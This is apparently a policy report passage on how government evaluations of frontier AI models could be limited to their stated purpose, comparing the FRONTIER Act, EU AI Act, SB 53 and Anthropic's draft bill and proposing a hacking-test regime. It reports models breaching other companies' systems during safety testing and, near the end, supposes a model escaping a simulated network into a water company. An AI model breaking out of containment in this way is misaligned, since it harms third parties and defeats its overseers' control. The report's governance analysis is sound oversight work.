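Suppose an outside evaluator reports to the Commerce Department that a company's model will help with cyberattacks if users phrase their requests cleverly. Section 5(r) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the report confidential by exempting it from the Freedom of Information Act, so officials can refuse a journalist who asks for it. But section 5(n) entitles the attorney general to the full report on request. If the Justice Department were also investigating the company over a merger, its lawyers could search the report for leads without disclosing it. The bill has no clause against this, though the rule that protects pilots' safety reports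 would forbid the equivalent.

Secrecy prevents some uses in practice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as a national victory if they had stayed confidential, and a prosecutor who relies on a secret report in court will probably have to reveal it. But an agency can use a report in many ways without making it public. It can follow up a lead, pass over a company for a contract, or let an executive know privately that it has read the report. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but that prohibition does not cover an agency that uses a trade secret without disclosing it.

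### The EU AI Act

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting a board of national representatives, evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models could pose. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code.

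Requests under both articles must state their legal basis and purpose. This is a useful safeguard against function creep because anyone with access to a request can compare a later use with it. The FRONTIER Act gives the attorney general a right to see reports without requiring a stated legal basis or purpose.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

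Of the rules in these articles, the deletion rule comes closest to a use restriction. A developer could reasonably argue that it implies one, since deleting data when its purpose ends would achieve little if officials could first use it for any other purpose. But the drafters could have settled the matter with one explicit sentence, which Article 78 lacks. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, states that information collected under it is to be used for the purposes of that law.

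The article also allows some disclosure. Officials may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement protects its secrecy. The article does not affect anyone's duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. Singapore's promise about contact-tracing data failed because of a general police power of this kind, though evaluation results are less likely than contact records to be useful in a murder investigation.

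The Act allows broad uses of evaluation results. Under Article 93, if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't call a ban function creep merely because it followed from a test, since the Act allowed for that from the start. The developer could still dispute whether the test was good enough evidence for a ban.

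Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The AI Office may not yet have used Article 92 to test a model, and until it does, nobody will know how strictly it reads Article 78.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws, as well as to check compliance. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, this evidence is meant to ease a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad policy if they regulate early but may leave people unprotected if they wait. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies ways to verify the companies' claims.

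Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The largest ones also send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public-records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Federal recipients could include the Commerce Department, which can restrict a company's exports, and the National Security Agency, which might be interested in a model's hacking skills for its own work.

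Informing policy is such a broad purpose that few regulatory uses could count as function creep. If California's legislature cited incident reports in a bill to license AI developers, that use would be consistent with SB 53's purpose, even if the companies that filed the reports were dismayed. Eurodac's original purpose ruled out many more uses.

Publication also limits what any use restriction could achieve. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, citing SB 53 and bills or laws in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Once a company has published a test result, a competitor, an investor or a foreign government can use it for anything, as people do with METR's chart, so a use restriction matters mainly for what developers hand over in confidence. Losing control over published results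 may be acceptable because publication lets outsiders check the company's claims.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors on 23 July, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. Section 5(b) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines this risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The evaluator would report to the company and the department at least every six months.

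Section 5(h) also lets the department order extra assessments to check an earlier finding, to see whether the company has fixed a problem, or to monitor a significant change in risk. It limits why officials may order a test, but not what they do with the result.

The secrecy rules vary by type of document. Under section 4(g)(3), only staff with a specific need to know may see incident reports and companies' confidential risk reports. This limits use somewhat, because someone has to explain why a colleague needs the document. But a manager may create a new need to know by giving an official a new task. The Freedom of Information exemption in section 5(r) covers only the evaluators' assessments and related material, so officials would need one of the Act's ordinary exemptions to withhold an incident report.

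State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and evaluators' assessments, but the bill is unclear about whether they would get the full assessments. Section 5(k) lets them receive the reports that evaluators send to the department. But section 5(j) gives them the redacted public version and a right to ask the department to review the redactions. They would have little need for that right if they already had the full text.

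A state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 also leaves states free to enforce general laws, such as consumer protection laws, and the bill does not stop an attorney general from using a confidential assessment to build a case under those laws. This could be defended as fair to customers whom the company had misled, but it would give companies a reason to be less open with their evaluators. A state could prevent this by limiting how its own officials use the assessments, because section 9 forbids new obligations on AI developers in certain areas, not rules for state officials.

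The bill requires companies and evaluators to keep full assessments and supporting material for at least five years. This helps anyone who later needs to check whether an evaluator missed something, but it also leaves the material available for uses nobody has thought of yet. The bill doesn't require the Commerce Department to delete its own copies.

The bill's penalties fall almost entirely on developers. Most violations of the testing and reporting rules would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. An evaluator that broke its obligations could lose its licence. The bill sets no penalty for an official who uses an assessment for an unrelated purpose, whereas Australia's contact-tracing law made misuse of the app's data a crime.

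The table compares the AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It omits Anthropic's draft because the leaked version was visibly unfinished.

| Question | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of evaluation or reporting | Check compliance; investigate systemic risk (Art. 92) | Produce evidence for future policy | Judge whether safeguards are adequate (§5(b)) |
| Permitted uses of results | Risk reduction, restriction or recall (Art. 93); fines (Art. 101). **Silent** on other uses | Informing policy; verifying companies' claims | Corrective action and enforcement (§5); emergency orders (§8). **Silent** on most other uses |
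| Confidentiality | Trade secrets, source code and security interests (Art. 78(1)) | Incident reports and internal risk summaries exempt from public-records requests | Need-to-know access (§4(g)(3)); assessments exempt from Freedom of Information requests (§5(r)) |
| Sharing between agencies | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements (Art. 78(4)–(5)) | Legislature, governor, federal government, other state agencies | US attorney general (§5(n)); state attorneys general who opt in (§§4(i), 5(k)) |
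| Retention | Authorities delete data when its purpose ends (Art. 78(2)) | Developers keep what they redact for five years | Developers and evaluators keep assessments at least five years (§5(l)). **Silent** on deletion by officials |
| Penalties for misuse | **Silent** on misuse by officials | Fines for developers' violations | **Silent** on misuse by officials |
| Expiry | **No sunset clause**; review every four years (Art. 112) | Yearly review of key definitions | **No sunset clause**; emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days (§8(e)–(f)) |

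### A single route for emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act firmly restricts one use. Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or limit a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under section 8(l), no federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on that ground in any other way. Courts could not read another law as allowing such a restriction unless that law expressly referred to section 8. Australia's Parliament used the same device to protect its ban on other uses of contact-tracing data from later laws. A developer could also sue over an order issued outside section 8, which makes the clause stronger than the disclaimer of licensing in Executive Order 14409.

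Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would have prevented the export order that took Fable 5 offline in June only if the government's reason for the order counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act reserves that term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could reply that they were worried about something slower, such as a foreign laboratory copying the model, and use export controls as before. The clause would help even less against a request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it only makes improper restrictions unenforceable and that request didn't need to be enforced.

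A proper order under section 8 might not have ended sooner than the June order, which lasted 18 days. The secretary can issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment, and without warning if the danger is too urgent. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. This process can therefore take 40 days, and a provisional order can last up to 45. Courts may not review the order until the secretary makes it final, except on certain constitutional claims.

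The company would gain a specific explanation, which the June letter lacked. The order would have to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would end the restriction. Committees of Congress would receive a copy within three days. The public might still learn little at first, because the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so if an intelligence agency lawfully used a model for hacking, the resulting harm would not be grounds for an emergency order.

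### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In June, Anthropic published a framework that supported giving governments the power to block dangerous models, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its staff then turned these ideas into legislative text for a few congressional offices, and Politico published a version on 16 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page draft with an empty findings section, three possible titles and blank penalty amounts. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would grade the largest developers' models every 180 days.

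Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the leaked draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The rival FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, and both bills give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but they differ in what happens after the report.

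| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department; no licence |
| Report of an imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can stop the model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| Length of the first order | Up to 45 days | 45 days initially |
| Role of the court | Reviews a final order, and overturns it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides beforehand, without deferring to the department or the evaluators |

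The threshold can still produce odd results. The risk of criminals using a model to attack a hospital, killing 30 patients and causing $400 million in damage, would fall below both figures. The risk of a thousand separate ransomware attacks costing $5 million each, or $5 billion in total, would also fall below them, at least under the FRONTIER Act, which counts only damage from a single incident. Evaluations also don't measure deaths or dollars, so an official would need many further assumptions to turn Kimi K3's score in a simulated network attack into an estimate of damage.

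Critics focused on the court's role in blocking a model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

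These two weaknesses would reinforce each other. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator was undemanding, the department might have little evidence to show a judge. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI could be irreversible.

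Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure to courts' existing ability to act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. He added that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

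The worry about abuse is understandable after the events of June, and a judge who could demand evidence might well have refused that order. Hashim is critical of the draft but reads it as the work of a company that a capricious executive had targeted.

Part of the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. Suppose that suspending a safe model for 45 days costs $2 billion, and that leaving a dangerous one available costs $50 billion. Suspension then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of danger, p, is above about 4 percent (p × 50 > (1 − p) × 2). A court that required danger to be more likely than not would refuse a petition to suspend a model with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, which would be a mistake on these figures. Defenders of a strong court can reply that the calculation depends on an honest estimate of p. An official who wants to punish a company can claim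 any probability, so someone independent has to test the claim.

Both concerns seem legitimate, and a bill could address them better than either text does. A court can act quickly. Mowshowitz notes that under workplace-safety law, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. A court could suspend a model for a few days on modest evidence and require much more evidence to extend the order. A judge would then review the case sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and officials would not have to prove their whole case while the danger continued.

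It is less clear whether the draft would have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that it barred any agency or official from suspending a model outside its court procedure, but Cimino wrote that it did not replace export controls or other national-security powers. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could have ignored the new procedure and sent the same letter again. This also weakens the critics' claim that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today, at least at the federal level. The claim is stronger for the states. According to Hashim, the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act does not do this.

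Anthropic has since retreated from parts of the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself, and that the team had gone beyond its intended task. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) adds that he called the override of state laws too broad. He now wants mandatory testing, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, the power to delay or block a release over serious safety risks, and federal law that serves mainly as a minimum standard. California could then keep SB 53 and add to it, whereas the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override much of it.

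## Which limits held and how a model evaluation could use them

AI laws contain few rules on how officials may use test results, so anyone designing an evaluation has to look elsewhere for limits that work. The government and security records include nine limits, with very different outcomes.

| System | Type of limit | What it stopped | How people got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | Legal purpose, and conditions on each police search | Probably most routine police searches | Lawmakers added purposes in 2013 and 2024 |
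| UK DNA database | Court ruling, then deletion and time limits | Further use of nearly 1.8 million profiles | Police searched custody photographs, which the limits did not cover |
| FBI searches under Section 702 | Opt-in setting, prior approval, written reasons | Most accidental searches for Americans | Agents used a filter that the software did not record as a search |
| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Ministers' promise | Nothing, once police wanted the data | Police had an older general power |
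| COVIDSafe (Australia) | Criminal ban that overrode other laws | Police use, as far as anyone knows | Intelligence agencies collected some data incidentally, as the Act allowed |
| Luca (Germany) | Legal ban and divided encryption keys | Police requests to the app's operator | A health office reportedly simulated an infection |
| Apple and Google's system | No central list of contacts | Searches for unknown contacts | Police could still check a known suspect's phone |
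| Pilots' safety reports | Independent custodian, and a ban on use in enforcement | FAA penalties based on the reports | Crimes and accidents fall outside the protection |
| US tax records | Confidentiality with listed exceptions | Two bulk requests from ICE | The IRS reinterpreted an exception |

### What it takes to undo a limit

A limit is easy to undo when it depends on how officials interpret a few words. The IRS reinterpreted its exception in about six months, and officials in Singapore did not need a new interpretation.

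A software setting is just as easy to reverse, but it applies to everyone, including staff who have never read the rules. Until Congress wrote the FBI's opt-in setting into law in 2024, the FBI could have undone it without asking anyone.

Passing a new statute usually takes longer, and it happens in public. The latest Eurodac law took eight years, which gave opponents time to object. A determined legislature can move faster, though. The UK Parliament widened the DNA database in 2001 and again with a law that took effect in 2004.

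Rebuilding a system is harder still, because to get a list of contacts out of Apple and Google's design, someone would have to change the software on people's phones and then wait for new data. NASA could start copying pilots' names tomorrow, but it couldn't recover the names it has already returned. Even if a later government repealed every legal limit in the table, it couldn't bring back information that somebody had deleted or never collected.

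The harder a limit is to undo, the harder it is to correct. The Dutch health ministry, for example, had to work around a design it could not change. It therefore makes sense to match the limit to the use. A developer that lends a model for testing is unlikely to accept its use for hacking, so a technical barrier suits that case. Officials may well need a warning about an attack in progress, so a rule that a named person can waive is better for warnings.

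### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the databases held information about thousands or millions of individuals, and the law gave those people rights. S. and Marper won because storing their DNA interfered with their private lives. A hacking score contains no information about anyone's private life, and the few companies that build frontier models have money and lawyers. These companies may also want secrecy for bad reasons, such as hiding a dangerous product from customers. The case for limits on AI testing therefore has to rest mainly on practical benefits. Developers will hand over more, and officials will make fewer decisions that a score can't support.

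Unlike asylum seekers and taxpayers, developers can also refuse to take part, and their own policies now determine much of what they share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of those policies, gave one developer high marks for promising to share results but noted that the developer did not require outside replication of its tests.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which American companies volunteer information about cyber threats, is a closer precedent than any of the databases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act protects companies from some lawsuits and exempts the information from disclosure laws. Under the U.S. Code, the information may not be "disclosed to, retained by, or used by" any federal agency for a purpose outside a fixed list. Regulators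 may not base enforcement actions on it, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

Congress has already given threat data the kind of protection that the AI bills lack. The act probably wouldn't cover most model evaluations, because it deals with signs of an attack, such as a malicious website, and doesn't specifically address AI. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may share less if the protections expire. If testing became compulsory, as it would for the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act, developers would lose the bargaining power that comes from being free to share less. They would then be closer to the position of taxpayers, who are required to disclose their information.

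AI test results also go out of date quickly, whereas a fingerprint identifies someone for life. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) for independent checks on developers, warns that a finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a company changes its model or safeguards. An old result soon loses most of its value, so less is lost by deleting it. Reusing it is also riskier, because an official who finds last year's result in a file may be reading about a product that no longer exists.

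The last difference is a reason for caution about strict limits. Unlike a fingerprint database during a search, a model might do something unexpected during a test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A tester who saw this happen would have to warn the other company, even if the rules allowed the test only for measuring ability.

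### A hacking test of an unreleased model

Suppose an American company is about to release a model and agrees to let the government test the model's hacking ability. Published proposals cover secure testing, independent assessors and results that expire. The rules below on forbidden uses, deletion, penalties and emergencies are mostly inferences from the earlier cases, and the time limits are examples.

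Before the test, the government and the company would publish its single purpose, which is to decide whether the model's hacking ability passes the threshold for a covered frontier model. They could keep the threshold and the tasks secret, but outsiders need to know the purpose to recognise a later change to it. The current US framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether its purpose has changed.

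The testers also write down their assumptions, for example that a model that fails the practice tasks would fail against a real network. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish and justify such assumptions, and argues that unless they do, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. Extending this duty to government testers is this report's inference.

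Eurodac's original "sole purpose" clause made the later change easy to identify, which is a reason to put an evaluation's purpose in writing. But a narrow test can overlook other dangers. In comments published by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, Brianna Rosen argued that abilities other than hacking should also count in decisions about covered models. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet a commitment "in form but not in substance", and they want auditors to be free to follow up what they find.

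Both objections concern what testers may look for, which the regime can define broadly. If testers notice that a model has a worrying skill in biology, they may tell the developer and propose a second test with its own published purpose. They may not pass the observation to another agency just because it might be useful.

**Who holds the materials.** An independent custodian runs the test. The company keeps control of its model. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides whether a model is covered, receives only the outcome. NASA is the independent custodian for pilots' reports.

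The NSA would be a poor custodian because it could use a strong hacking model in its own work. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CAISI has the right skills but too little independence from the Commerce Department and the White House.

The best available candidate is a federally funded research centre, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes. The Federation's list includes MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. It acknowledges that an extra body would add time and expense, but considers this manageable. The centres' dependence on the Defense Department is a more serious weakness. A fixed contract that officials can't cancel over a result they dislike would help, though it would not make a centre as disinterested as NASA.

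**The test room.** The company doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the custodian doesn't want the company to see the tasks and train on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a way to protect both. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. It works as follows:

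1. One side starts the enclave. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the software they expected.
2. The company uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test. Neither can see what the other has uploaded.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided the hidden code can call only approved functions that can't send data out.
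4. The code runs only after both sides approve it. They agree in advance who will receive the result.
5. The enclave releases the result and shuts down.

The fourth step is the most useful against function creep. An official who wanted to ask the enclave a new question would need new code and the company's approval, so no one could change the purpose by reinterpreting a phrase. The approval requirement also gives the company a veto, which it could use to block a difficult test. The custodian should therefore record every refusal, and the NSA should treat the model as untested. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

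The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and private questions on topics including cyberattacks and weapons. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, evaluated the answers. According to the paper, the extra computing was less than 5 percent, and the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review.

The results are promising, but the protection was incomplete. Google could not replace all of its proprietary code with open code in time, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. AVERI also had to trust the report on what the enclave was running, because Google's own services signed and verified it. The model fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. A hacking test would be harder still, because the enclave would have to contain a simulated network for the model to attack.

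Until enclaves can do this, the custodian would need a guarded room. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list safeguards that other industries already use. Testers get temporary accounts that expire automatically and can open only what their task requires. They read sensitive documents on site, and an audit trail records what they do. These measures are weaker than an enclave because they depend on people following rules, and they take up the time of company staff who may have little experience with them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a general gap between the secure testing that is possible and what is done in practice.

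The NSA learns only whether a model's score is above the threshold, below it, or too close to call. For example, a score of 46 out of 100 would be too close to call against a threshold of 40. The full transcripts are not released because they may contain working attacks and because other agencies would want them, much as police came to value custody photographs once software could search them.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 proposal, would have companies share more by giving a government safety institute their full methods and results. The institute would publish a summary. That works if the institute has no other use for the material, which is why the full record here goes only to the custodian.

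A serious drawback of a three-way answer is that the NSA can't see whether the custodian made a mistake. A second team from another research centre should therefore re-mark some transcripts inside the room. If a marking error affected 10 of 100 transcripts, a random check of 20 would find at least one of them about nine times in ten. If it affected only two, the check would miss both almost two times in three, so the team would need to read every transcript when the score is near the threshold.

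Only the custodian's testers and the second team see the transcripts. The developer gets a description of the weaknesses they found so that it can improve its safeguards, but it doesn't get the tasks. If the model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the custodian reports it to that software's maker and to the patch clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's hackers don't see the flaw first, because developers would have little reason to lend a model if the government kept such flaws for its own attacks. The hackers would lose some useful tools, and officials could reasonably argue that this makes the country less safe in some cases.

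A statute could list what officials may do with the evaluation material and forbid every other use. Officials could use it to decide whether the model is covered, help the company fix the model, get software flaws patched and respond to an emergency. The closed list follows the 2015 act. Congress set a similar limit on mandatory reports of cyber incidents, which officials may use "solely for" the purposes listed in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*.

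An AI testing law could have a shorter list than the 2015 act by leaving out the fraud, espionage and trade-secret crimes that the act includes. The ban should also cover anything officials derive from the material, as the rule for pilots' reports does, and should override older powers unless a later law expressly refers to the ban, as Australia's did. Otherwise an agency could rely on those older powers, as Singapore's police did. The drawback is that some harmless or even valuable uses will have to wait until Congress permits them.

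Until Congress acts, a contract could contain the same terms. The company could enforce it, unlike the executive order, but the contract would bind only the agencies that signed it.

**Logging.** The system logs all access to the material, including through filters and previews, because the FBI's log missed a filter that worked like a search. Staff also record the requests they refuse, and the custodian publishes the yearly totals, which are missing for both the FBI and Eurodac.

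An independent reviewer with a fixed term, modelled on the UK's Biometrics Commissioner, visits the test room to watch people work and can order data to be deleted. This adds another office to pay for. The logs also need protection, since a detailed record of a hacking test would be useful to an attacker.

**Deletion.** The custodian destroys the transcripts 90 days after the decision, unless the company disputes the result or the reviewer is investigating. The custodian keeps the outcome, the model version and the test code. Under a similar rule, British police destroy a cheek swab within six months and keep only the DNA profile.

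Good auditing practice, however, favors keeping records over deleting them. Brundage and colleagues want enough documentation for another auditor to verify the results, and the FRONTIER Act would make companies and evaluators keep their material for at least five years. The custodian can partly address this concern by rerunning the stored test, if the company keeps the old version of the model. But a second run may go differently, and if someone later used the model in a serious attack, investigators would want to know exactly what the testers had seen, which they could not recover from deleted records.

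A result expires after six months, or sooner if the company materially changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose the same kind of expiry for audit findings, but note that nobody has agreed how large a change should count. Frequent retesting would be expensive, and companies would have an incentive to describe every change as minor.

The government's power to run the programme should also have a sunset clause, but the protection for what companies hand over should not. Under the 2015 act, that protection lapsed on 30 September 2025 and, after a short renewal, again on 30 January 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). Congress revived it on 3 February, but only until the end of September. By November a stopgap had extended it to 11 December, and industry groups were asking for an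 extension to 2035, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that companies can't easily plan around this. The law at least preserves legal protection for anything a company did while the law was in force. Permanent protection could outlive its usefulness, but Congress could still repeal it openly.

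The rules for a model evaluation could make it a crime for an official to knowingly use the material for a forbidden purpose, as Australia's contact-tracing law does. They could also let the company ask a court to set aside any decision based on that use. German prosecutors dropped a case based on an improperly used contact slip, which suggests that losing the benefit of a forbidden use can matter as much as punishment.

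Honest mistakes should lead to correction and training. Otherwise testers may avoid even permitted uses, as FBI agents did under the "wall". A lawyer on call, who can tell testers within an hour what the rules allow, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Three requests

| Request | Refused | Allowed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procurement office wants a ranking of models | Scores and threshold results | A separate test designed for buyers | The custodian, with no discretion to agree |
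| An export-control office wants the transcripts | The transcripts and anything derived from them | The office's own investigation, or a new test the company accepts | The custodian refuses; only Congress can add the use |
| Testers find an imminent danger outside the purpose | Any use beyond dealing with that danger | An immediate warning | The custodian's director, then the independent reviewer |

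If a federal office is choosing between three AI models that the custodian has tested and asks which did best, the custodian has to refuse, because buying software is not on the list of permitted uses. The answer would also be of little use, since a model that is better at hacking may be a better tool for a security team but a worse choice for a benefits office.

The buyers could commission a test that resembles their own work. They could also use the new AI Technology Evaluation from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which will grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

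The office might then ask each company to supply its own result. The law has to forbid this too, because a company that wants the contract could hardly refuse. Australia dealt with the same problem by banning employers from forcing staff to install its app.

If government buyers required audits, as Brundage and colleagues want, companies would have a strong reason to accept them, which is a good argument against so strict a separation. The regime can let a buyer require an audit designed for purchasing decisions, but it can't let buyers see what a company disclosed in a confidential hacking test, or companies would start preparing for that test with sales in mind. This separation means the government will sometimes pay twice for similar work and may occasionally buy a model whose weaknesses another part of the government already knows.

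The export-control office is worried that foreign hackers will use the model, so it asks for the transcripts of this test and every other test since June. This is the hardest request to refuse, because the office has a serious security purpose and evidence might lead it to a better decision than the one on Fable 5.

The custodian still refuses. If companies expected their transcripts to be used in an export case, they would be less willing to lend their most capable models, and the government would learn less about all of them. What happened with the tax records also shows how an exception for one investigation can turn into a bulk transfer.

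The office keeps its own powers, as the FAA can still use radar records to punish a pilot. It can question the company or study a jailbreak that someone reports. If it has a precise question, such as whether the jailbreak enables attacks that public models can't already carry out, it can propose a new test with its own published purpose. A company has a reason to agree if it thinks the result will clear it, but will probably refuse if it expects a bad result. The office may then base a restriction on weaker evidence than the government already holds. Congress could decide that this drawback is too serious and add export control to the list, but it would have to do so openly.

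**The emergency.** During the test, the model gets out of the simulated network and into the computers of a water company. The purpose covers only a decision about the threshold, so without an exception the testers could not lawfully use what they know to warn anyone. The emergency exception works like this:

1. Any tester may stop the test and alert the custodian's director, without asking a lawyer first.
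2. The director decides whether there is a specific and imminent threat to life or of serious damage. If so, the director immediately warns the water company, the developer and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and gives them only what they need to respond.
3. Within 72 hours the director sends written reasons to the independent reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the warning was unjustified, everyone who received the material must delete it.
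4. Officials may use the warning only to deal with this danger. They may offer it as evidence for a temporary restriction on the model, but they still need a separate legal power to impose one.
5. The custodian reports the emergency to Congress within 30 days. If the same kind of danger occurs again, the government must propose adding it to the published purpose.

The third step comes from Eurodac's rule for urgent searches. The fifth is an inference from how function creep usually happens. If officials use an exception every month, it has become a normal function, and someone should have to justify it as one.

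The word "imminent" will cause trouble, because a director who reads it broadly could turn the exception into a general channel to other agencies, and one who fears criticism might wait too long. Danger can also build slowly. If the testers found the model unusually good at helping beginners design a pathogen, there might be no risk to anyone that week, but waiting for a new test could still be a mistake. The director could tell the developer immediately, which is already a permitted use. If the developer did nothing and planned to release the model within days, the director could reasonably treat the threat as imminent, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the director was right.
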